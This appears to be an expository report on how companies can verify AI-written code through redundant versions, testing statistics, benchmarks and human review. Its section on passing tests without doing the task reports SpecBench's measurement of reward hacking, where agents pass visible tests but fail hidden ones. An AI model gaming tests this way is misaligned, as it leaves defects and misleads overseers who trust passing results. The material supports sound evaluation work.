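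With AI agents, a company can now get a second version of a program in minutes and compare the outputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different products did not reliably help. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

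The most common shared error was geometric. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Comparing two programs with this error would not reveal it, since both give the same wrong answer.

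Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. When they took the majority result from each possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual programs' failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so voting would help a company much less if it had already excluded its worst program. The study also used only one specification and one run of each combination.

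A second check is more useful when it tends to miss different defects from the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 2% of one half of the defects and 38% of the other, and the second check misses 38% of the first half and 2% of the second. Together they miss about 0.8% of all defects, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to diverse development methods and found that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. A pump company would probably gain more by adding a simulated battery test to its code review than by adding another reviewer.

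### What a clean test run proves

A company can also test the finished product directly and count failures. Suppose the engineer runs the new alarm code through 3,000 simulated battery discharges and it never fails. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of it passing all 3,000 tests would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. She can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. In general, n tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, at the same level of confidence.

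This limit applies to how often the code fails in use, not to whether it contains a defect. Calculating it requires no information about who wrote the code, which makes it attractive for AI-produced work. But the tests have to resemble real use. If nobody in a simulation silences an alarm 70 times, the simulation can't show what happens when a nurse does. The tests must also be independent. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found no errors among 178 claims made by an AI code-review system, but declined to use the rule to set an upper limit on the system's error rate because the rule assumes independent trials.

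If the engineer finds a fault and has it repaired, she needs a new clean run or good reason to think the repair introduced no new faults.

For the most critical systems, the required number of tests is impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

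Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the rate of improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated that finding the last fault that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other is to run three versions and multiply their failure rates, but the company has to prove that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures, and the company would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

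The same difficulty affects stacked checks. If two checks each miss 2% of defects, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.04%. To confirm that figure directly by the 3/n rule, the company would have to put about 7,500 known defects through both checks, with none getting past both.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion about testing. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, she must first see it run for a billion hours without failing. She can claim more only if she had strong grounds for confidence before the test. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours wants to claim a median time to failure of a million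 hours, and she essentially has to believe the claim before she starts.

Those grounds would have to come from outside the test, for example from evidence about the people or process that produced the program, so producer qualification becomes more important as the acceptable failure rate falls. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that such evidence is also weak. If a development method has succeeded on all of n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 95% after 20 successes. A company could put an AI agent through thousands of projects, but it would still have the original problem of establishing that each result met the very low failure rate.

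Testing may still be feasible for some safety functions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a function is used only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, one machine would need about 1.3 years to test it to the same flight requirement. A low-battery alarm might be such a function. Several hundred machines could finish the tests in about a day. Butler and Finelli warned that such figures are optimistic, partly because someone or something also has to decide whether each result is correct.

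In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject. They noted that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems, and that faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible. The main doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether a result is right. If there is a 1% chance that the simulated battery behaves wrongly in a way that hides failures, running another million discharges would not reduce that chance.

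### Measuring a miss rate with planted defects

The company must know m to use the formula. It cannot learn m from ordinary reviews, because nobody knows about the defects that reviewers missed. The usual solution is *defect seeding*, in which someone inserts known defects into some items and mixes those items with sound ones. Reviewers then examine everything without knowing which items contain planted defects. The share of planted defects they miss estimates m, and the share of sound items they reject estimates f.

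If the reviewers miss four out of 200 planted defects, the estimated miss rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 5%. For a producer with a 10% defect rate, the residual defect rate would then be between about 0.06% and 0.55%.

Repeating the same cases adds less information than it seems to. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and had four AI review set-ups examine each piece three times. Each set-up found the defect in between 9 and 22 of its 24 reviews. Two of the differences between set-ups looked statistically significant when Kwon treated the 24 results as independent, but neither did after he allowed for the three repeats of each case. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and set-up, the reviewer found the defect either every time or never. About 14 such combinations would be expected if all the cases were equally hard for a given set-up. Kwon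 estimates that a useful comparison would need 12 to 25 cases, and that more repeats would not help. This is a small preprint by a single author, but the problem applies to any company that reviews the same ten planted defects every month.

Scoring the results also takes care. Kwon found that people scoring by hand in an earlier round had recorded findings from four runs whose answers were empty.

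More seriously, planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. People can plant only the kinds of defect they think of, and reviewers are likely to look for the same kinds. If the specification omits a hazard, planting defects that violate it won't test whether reviewers notice the omission.

Natural defects have also survived earlier checks. The producer has usually compiled the code and run some tests, which remove the obvious mistakes, whereas a planted defect may never have been through those checks. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults appeared in more than one version, and these shared faults were generally more obscure. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings. One version that passed its 200 acceptance tests used the wrong variable to look up a coordinate, and because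 of this it failed 1,297 of the million later tests. At that rate, 200 random tests had a 77% chance of missing the fault.

The same thing happens during years of repairs because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Someone planting defects is unlikely to choose such faults and would struggle to invent them.

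A company that underestimates its reviewers' miss rate can badly underestimate how many defects remain. Suppose reviewers find 80% of the planted defects and also find 12 natural ones. If natural defects are equally easy to find, there were about 15 in total, and about 3 remain. If reviewers find only 40% of natural defects, there were about 30, and about 18 remain.

A company can make the measurement more realistic by using old defects that its reviewers missed and that were found later, such as an alarm fault reported by a hospital. It can also run planted defects through the producer's usual tests first and count only those the tests miss. Better still, it can collect defective work that the same agent produced and that a slower, more thorough check caught. Even this collection leaves out defects that no check has found, so the company should treat the measured miss rate as the lowest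 plausible value.

### When checks can replace evidence about the producer

A company can accept AI-produced work without separate evidence about the producer if it meets six conditions:

1. The specification is adequate. It covers everything that matters for the intended use, including unusual conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, since no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

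2. The miss rate is low and the company knows it. It has to be low enough for the worst plausible producer, and the company must have measured it on the kinds of defect this producer makes. Unless the check catches every kind, the company needs at least a sample of the producer's defective work. It also has to limit retries.

3. The checks cover all the work. Suppose p is 10% and the check misses 2% of defects. If a tenth of the changes skip the check, the residual defect rate rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. The check must also examine every property that matters, since a test of when an alarm sounds reveals nothing about whether a nurse can hear it.

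4. The checks are independent, if the company multiplies their miss rates. Two AI models may overlook the same defects, as may two human reviewers. Where the company cannot show independence, it has to measure how many defects get past all the checks together.

5. There is enough capacity to check properly. On the task that the agent fails 95% of the time, the engineer has to examine about four attempts for every one she accepts. If she can read ten changes carefully in a day and the agent submits 40, a miss rate measured on careful reviews no longer describes her work.

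6. The errors that remain are recoverable. Even at a residual defect rate of 0.2%, about two in every 1,000 accepted changes are defective. The company must be able to notice a fault and reverse it before it does serious harm. If the first failure could kill a patient, the acceptable rate may be too low to demonstrate by testing, and the company would need other strong grounds for confidence before it relied on the work.

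## Testing AI-written code

Tests usually take less effort than other checks on code, because a computer can rerun them after every change. As AI agents write more code than people can read, tests may become the only check. A test gives part of a program an input and compares the result with an expected value. For the pump, a test might set a simulated battery to 15 minutes of charge and check that the second alarm sounds.

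### What a pass establishes

Testing a change usually involves running the project's *regression tests*, which check that existing features still work, and writing new tests for whatever the change should add or repair. A new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, because a test that passes on both gives no evidence that the change did anything.

Much of the evidence about such tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before a human developer fixed it. The model then writes a *patch*, a set of edits, without seeing the tests. The patch must pass the tests that accompanied the human fix and a set of regression tests. Conditions are worse at many companies,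 where agents can read or write the tests.

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines, or of the alternative paths through it, that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, since tests can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. We can conclude much less from high coverage. For example, a test could run every line of the alarm code but check only that the program doesn't crash. That test would still pass if the five-minute alarm sounded at two minutes.

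*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. It calls a patch *plausible* if it passes a particular set of tests, and *correct* only if it does what its users need under all the conditions it will meet. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected results for certain inputs on a certain machine. Even this depends on the software that runs the tests and reads their results. In one audit the review describes, fixing errors in how SWE-bench's software read the test logs changed the outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

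### How much wrong code passes

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how many wrong patches SWE-bench Verified's tests accept by writing stronger tests. They first had a language model write tests for code related to each fix but never run by the existing tests. Then they had it write deliberately wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and add tests to reject them.

One task concerned Django, a website framework that has to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it but failed the new test because they did not convert other kinds of password, such as a number, into text.

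The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents that had passed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted the published results for all 39 agents and found that the tests had rejected 2,682 of 14,446 patches (18.6%). In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 46% to wrong logic and 29% to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed related ones.

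The 18.6% estimates the residual defect rate, and the tests' miss rate is higher. The top agent's patches passed the original tests on 78.8% of the tasks, but passed the stronger tests on only 62.2%. The original tests therefore rejected its patches on 21.2% of tasks and accepted patches that the stronger tests rejected on another 16.6%. If the two sets of tests together rejected every defective patch and no correct ones, the original tests missed 44% of the agent's defective patches.

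Some of the verdicts were probably wrong, because the stronger tests also derive from the human fix and may require details that nobody asked for. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found such tests in 53 of them, and revised or removed those tests before calculating these figures. Shen and colleagues, who needed reliable labels for an experiment with AI reviewers, then rechecked 60 rejected Django patches and judged eight of them correct. They also reclassified three passing patches as incorrect, which left 55 incorrect patches. A language model flagged 32 of those because the failing test might check something the problem description did not require. If only two in five of the extra rejections were right, the original tests would still have missed about a quarter of the top agent's defective patches.

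People cannot always settle these cases either. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers compared passing patches with the human fixes and examined 77 whose behavior differed suspiciously. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A company with a more precise specification would have fewer such cases.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic grading with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. It recruited four maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. Five models had written the changes. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the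 newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them which changes came from people, and they accepted only 68% of these 47. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

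The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some solved it but broke other code, and others were of poor quality, for example because they were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions. Quality alone accounted for a larger share of the rejections of Claude Opus 4's work than of its predecessor's. Poor quality makes code harder to maintain but is not necessarily a defect in the sense used here, so fewer than half of the passing changes had defects.

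METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and could not revise their work after a review, whereas human developers usually can. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable changes, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The caveat matters a lot for judging the models' ability but less for judging the tests, because a company that accepts the first patch to pass will get the same kind of unrevised work.

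The study has other limits. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when software engineers screened 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many unfair tests remained. It had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

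In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before the tests check its behavior. In another 18.8%, the tests required work that the problem description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check two other bugs that the human developer fixed at the same time.

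OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed.

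These audits weaken METR's estimate of a 24-point gap, which assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch the grader rejected. If maintainers would have accepted some of them, the true gap is smaller. METR checked 31 rejected patches covering 27 problems and found wrongly rejected patches for only one problem, but it did not choose the patches at random. METR's finding about patches that passed the grader does not depend on this assumption.

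A test that rejects correct code wastes an engineer's time and can make the code worse. If the pump company lets its agent retry until every test passes, the agent may change correct alarm code to pass a faulty test.

Over-strict tests also favour a model that has memorised the original fix, because it may reproduce the function name the tests expect. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. If a model passes this way, the result partly reflects memorisation, and the company can't expect the same success on private code that the model wasn't trained on.

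### When the AI also writes the tests

An agent that writes the alarm code will often write the tests for it too. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studies this practice in a 21,000-line program whose code and 1,467 tests were all written by Claude models. The transcripts show mistakes that the AI corrected before it saved a finished version, so the project's history does not record them.

Leith examined 105 occasions when the AI wrote code and ran tests. On 15 of them (14.3%), a test failed because of a real mistake. The new test was wrong in eight cases, and the code was wrong in four. In the other three, the AI had changed the code correctly but had not updated older tests to match. An agent that always trusted its tests would have changed the code in the eight cases where the new test was wrong.

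The count includes only mistakes that made a test fail. If the agent misreads the specification as requiring the pump's last warning at two minutes, it may write both the code and the test to match, and the test will pass. Under Leith's method, this would count among the 90 occasions without a failure. The study also covers only one project and one user.

Wu and colleagues describe a study that gives some idea of how often AI-written tests accept wrong code. The study ran AI-written patches against AI-generated tests and then against the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet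 and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and newer ones may write better tests.

Generated tests can also preserve an existing fault. If an agent runs faulty alarm code and records its output as the expected result, the test will pass while the fault remains. Someone should work out the expected values from the specification before looking at what the program does. The temperature test that compared a function with itself would break this rule.

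### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model may also learn to pass the tests without doing everything the user wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two sets of tests for each program. The agent could see the tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined the same features as a real user would. An agent that had built what the specification described should pass both sets.

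All the leading agents did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but their programs failed more of the hidden ones. The gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an agent could also produce it by trying and failing to make the features work together. The code is defective either way. The cause matters more when the company decides whether to trust the agent's next change, because an agent that aims to pass the tests will tend to leave defects in behavior the tests don't cover.

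The pump company can use the same method. It could show the agent tests for each alarm time and for the silence button, but hold back a test in which a nurse silences the 15-minute alarm and then swaps the battery. It should also prevent the agent from editing the tests or finding the hidden ones. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

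Wu and colleagues point out that a held-back test no longer provides independent evidence after a model has used its result to revise the code. If an engineer tells the agent which held-back test failed, she needs a new one for the next version.

### Code that works but is insecure

Ordinary tests mostly use the kinds of inputs that would come from users who want the program to work. An attacker sends inputs that no such user would send, so a program can pass all its functional tests and still be vulnerable to attack.

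Recent measurements of how often working AI-written code is insecure differ widely. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), five of six models wrote working code on about 90% of 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on 25%, so roughly seven in ten of its working programs were insecure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 other tasks. Its code worked in 94.2% of attempts and was both working and secure in 86.7%, so about 8% of its working programs were insecure.

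The tasks and models differ, so a company can't tell from either figure how much of its own working code is insecure. Retrying did not solve the problem in the second study, where six of the 48 tasks had no secure solution in any of five attempts. When the prompt also asked for security, more of the programs were secure but fewer worked, and the share that were both secure and working rose only to 87.9%.

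*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) gives an example of tests that missed a vulnerability. The model Kimi-2.6 wrote programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. The instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, which attackers can use to smuggle in data. Three of the programs did not apply the rule and just joined the fragments in order. All three passed every public test, but those tests only checked that the programs accepted good messages. Of 25 conclusive attacks on the three programs, 22 succeeded.

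Test results can lead an agent to add a weakness. In the same study, attacks on web software written by another model succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% of the time when it could revise its code to pass tests.

Functional tests sometimes reject secure code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a program that failed a test because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test used "pass1".

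Security tests have to include the attack and check that it fails. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) builds such tests from features that human developers first wrote insecurely and later repaired, and asks agents to write those features again without mentioning the danger. A pump company could do the same with its own past vulnerabilities. Agents can also write security tests themselves. In *SecureVibe* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were more often secure when the model had planned and tested for the relevant security requirement.

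### What ordinary tests miss and how to recover some of it

The table gives examples of defects that could survive a normal set of tests on the pump.

| Kind of defect | Example | What may find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | The battery warning covers the drug rate on the screen | Review of the specification, hazard analysis |
| Rare input | Silencing an alarm 70 times disables the pump | Fuzzing, property-based tests |
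| Timing | The alarm sounds late if the pump is saving its log | Repeated tests on the real device under load |
| Damage to other code | A new alarm routine stops the pump from recording doses | All regression tests, comparison with the old version |
| Security | Someone on the hospital network sends a false battery reading | Tests that include attacks, fuzzing |

Timing faults are hard to reproduce because they depend on which of two operations finishes first. The operations may finish in the same order in a thousand simulated runs, but occasionally finish in the reverse order on a busy pump.

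Running all the developers' tests is an easy way to find some of the damage a patch does to other code. In one audit that Wu and colleagues describe, 68 of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's selected tests failed the full set.

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and watching for crashes or memory errors. Testers don't have to supply the correct outputs, because a crash is almost always wrong. Opad, a tool that looks only for such failures, rejected 321 of 427 patches that had passed their tests but that researchers had labelled wrong. Those patches came from older automatic repair programs, and the rate may differ for a language model's mistakes. Fuzzing would not detect an alarm that sounds at the wrong time without crashing. A clean run also doesn't support the 3/n limit on the failure rate unless the inputs resemble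 real use.

A *property-based test* checks a rule that must hold for every input, using inputs the computer generates. The engineer might require that the pump never shuts down on battery unless the one-minute alarm has sounded. The computer would then try thousands of sequences of charge levels, button presses and battery swaps. This can find combinations that nobody thought to test, but a person still has to come up with the rule.

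If a trusted version of the program exists, a computer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Wu and colleagues report that random tests, with the human fix as the trusted version, exposed 274 of 381 wrong patches. The tests also flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct, ten of which proved wrong on inspection. For the pump, the engineer could compare the new code with the old wherever the change should make no difference.

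*Mutation testing* evaluates the tests rather than the product. Someone deliberately adds small faults to the code, such as changing "less than 5 minutes" to "less than 4", and checks whether any test fails. If the tests catch 40 of 50 such faults, they miss 20% of faults of that kind. As with other defect seeding, real defects may be harder to find than the planted ones.

Mutation testing is still more informative than coverage. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the first batch of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests that ran more of the code raised the number only to 198, while adding tests written to catch deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. AI agents can do mutation testing too. Leith found that Claude sometimes broke its own code on purpose, confirmed that a test failed, and restored the code.

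## Human review of AI-written code

A person reading code can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for. The engineer at the pump company might see that the countdown still uses the old battery's charge after a nurse swaps the battery, even though no test includes a swap. Whether she notices depends a good deal on how much time she has and what she already believes about the code.

### Inspection and ordinary approval

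The strictest kind of review is the formal inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM and described in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A trained moderator leads a small team, usually the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Each member first studies the material alone, with a checklist of mistakes found in earlier inspections. The team then meets, and one member paraphrases the code aloud while the others look for errors. They record errors without discussing repairs. The author makes the repairs afterwards, and the moderator confirms them. The team covers roughly 100 lines an hour, and Fagan limited sessions to about two hours because tired people find fewer errors.

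Most companies now use a much lighter procedure. The author submits a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, with a short description. A colleague sees the added and removed lines, can comment on them, and either approves the change or asks for revisions. One approval is often enough. The procedure sets no reading rate, so an approval given after ten seconds of reading may look the same in the records as one given after an hour.

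### What reviewers find

Fagan reported that in a trial on one program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the detected errors and testing found the rest. The count excludes errors that nobody found, so inspections caught at most 82% of all the errors. The figure covers inspections of both the design and the code.

People find fewer defects when they review code alone. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used data from a training course in which engineers reviewed their own programs. Those who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found a little more than half of the defects.

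Many review comments have little to do with whether the program works. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the findings of nine reviews in industry and 23 by students. About 75% of the findings did not affect what the program visibly did. They concerned problems such as confusing names and poor structure, which make code harder to change later. This figure doesn't measure how many defects the reviewers missed, but it does make a long list of comments on the alarm code weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught a late alarm.

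Security flaws are especially easy to miss. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the average developer found a little over two. More experienced developers were not reliably better.

These miss rates range from about a fifth to two thirds. If 10% of a producer's changes are defective, about 2% of the changes a company accepts would be defective at the lowest miss rate and about 7% at the highest.

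All these reviewers also read code that people had written. Few controlled studies give people AI-written code with known defects and count how many they find, so a company is unlikely to find a published miss rate for its own case. METR's study comes fairly close. Its maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, but nobody knew how many defects those changes contained, so a miss rate can't be calculated from their decisions.

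The older figures may be too optimistic for AI-written code. A careless human programmer often leaves visible signs, such as inconsistent names or a half-finished comment, and reviewers learn to slow down when they see them. A language model can make a serious mistake in otherwise tidy code. The colleague who submitted the code may also be unable to explain why a line is there, because they didn't write it.

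Many developers say they don't fully understand the AI-written code they approve. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers. The survey report's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if human review looks strained. About 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code.

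### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on what an automated system reports instead of looking at other evidence. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), people did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. People with the computer missed events that it failed to point out, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

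Before reading any code, a reviewer gets similar cues from the green tick for passing tests and the agent's own summary of its changes. In the LeadDev survey, 11% of respondents said they mostly checked that AI-written code ran and passed its tests, which a computer had already checked.

An AI-written review can have the same effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs and gave some of the experts a review written by a language model to start from. Those experts concentrated on the places that review flagged and searched less elsewhere. They reported more minor problems than experts who worked unaided, but did not report a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

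A good producer may also make its reviewers less attentive. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading code is a different task, and the effect may be weaker there. But if it holds at all, a company cannot assume that a reviewer's miss rate on a test set full of defects also applies to code from an agent that is nearly always right.

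### What volume does to review

At 200 lines an hour, the forty lines of alarm code take twelve minutes to read. An engineer with two hours a day for review can read ten such changes. If the agent submits 40, she needs eight hours. Suppose she reads ten carefully, missing 20% of their defects, and approves the other 30 unread. Her overall miss rate is then 80%. For an agent with a 10% defect rate, the residual defect rate is 8.2%, compared with 2.2% if she had read all 40 carefully, although the records show a human approval for every change.

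*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change submitted by a person, measured in significant lines of code, grew by 105.9% in a year, and that the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines to review. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

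*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

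| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes tripled, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month but came to approve roughly twice as many changes without comment.

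This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. A defect that makes a pump fail only after a nurse silences an alarm 70 times would probably not show up within two weeks. AI reviewers may also have caught some of the defects in code that people no longer read.

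The typical company seems to have responded to coding agents by reviewing more. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's working paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% and on coding fell by 22.7%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

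Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams using AI were rubber-stamping its code, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still cautions that the firms may be more disciplined than most, since they all pay for software that analyses their engineering work, and that the paper has no data on outages.

The paper's October version gave somewhat different estimates. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review had lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the share of changes human reviewers sent back for correction had nearly doubled, which makes it unlikely that reviewers were widely approving changes without checking them.

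But a firm could match Chen and Stratton's averages and still merge a lot of code that nobody has read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average number of human comments on a developer's changes also rose after the target, while the share of changes with a written human review nearly halved. Reviewers may have examined some changes closely and let the rest through.

Hiring more reviewers helps only slowly because new staff take time to learn the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. More AI effort doesn't easily make up for missing human effort either. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution between the two of only 0.25, where a value near zero would mean that one can hardly replace the other.

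Companies have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by setting targets for approval times. Reviewers can meet such a target by reading less, and the company's dashboard would show the same improvement as if they had become more efficient.

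### When two reviewers rely on each other

A company might require two approvals to reduce the risk of missed defects. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer misses defects that the first also missed, and nuclear engineers have a standard way to estimate that. Swain and Guttmann (1983) describe it in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

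Let N be the share of defects that the second checker would miss working alone. For each of five levels of dependence, the handbook gives a formula for the share of the first checker's missed defects that the second checker also misses. The table applies the formulas to two checkers who would each miss 10% of defects alone.

| Dependence | Formula | Second checker misses, of what the first missed | Both miss |
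|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
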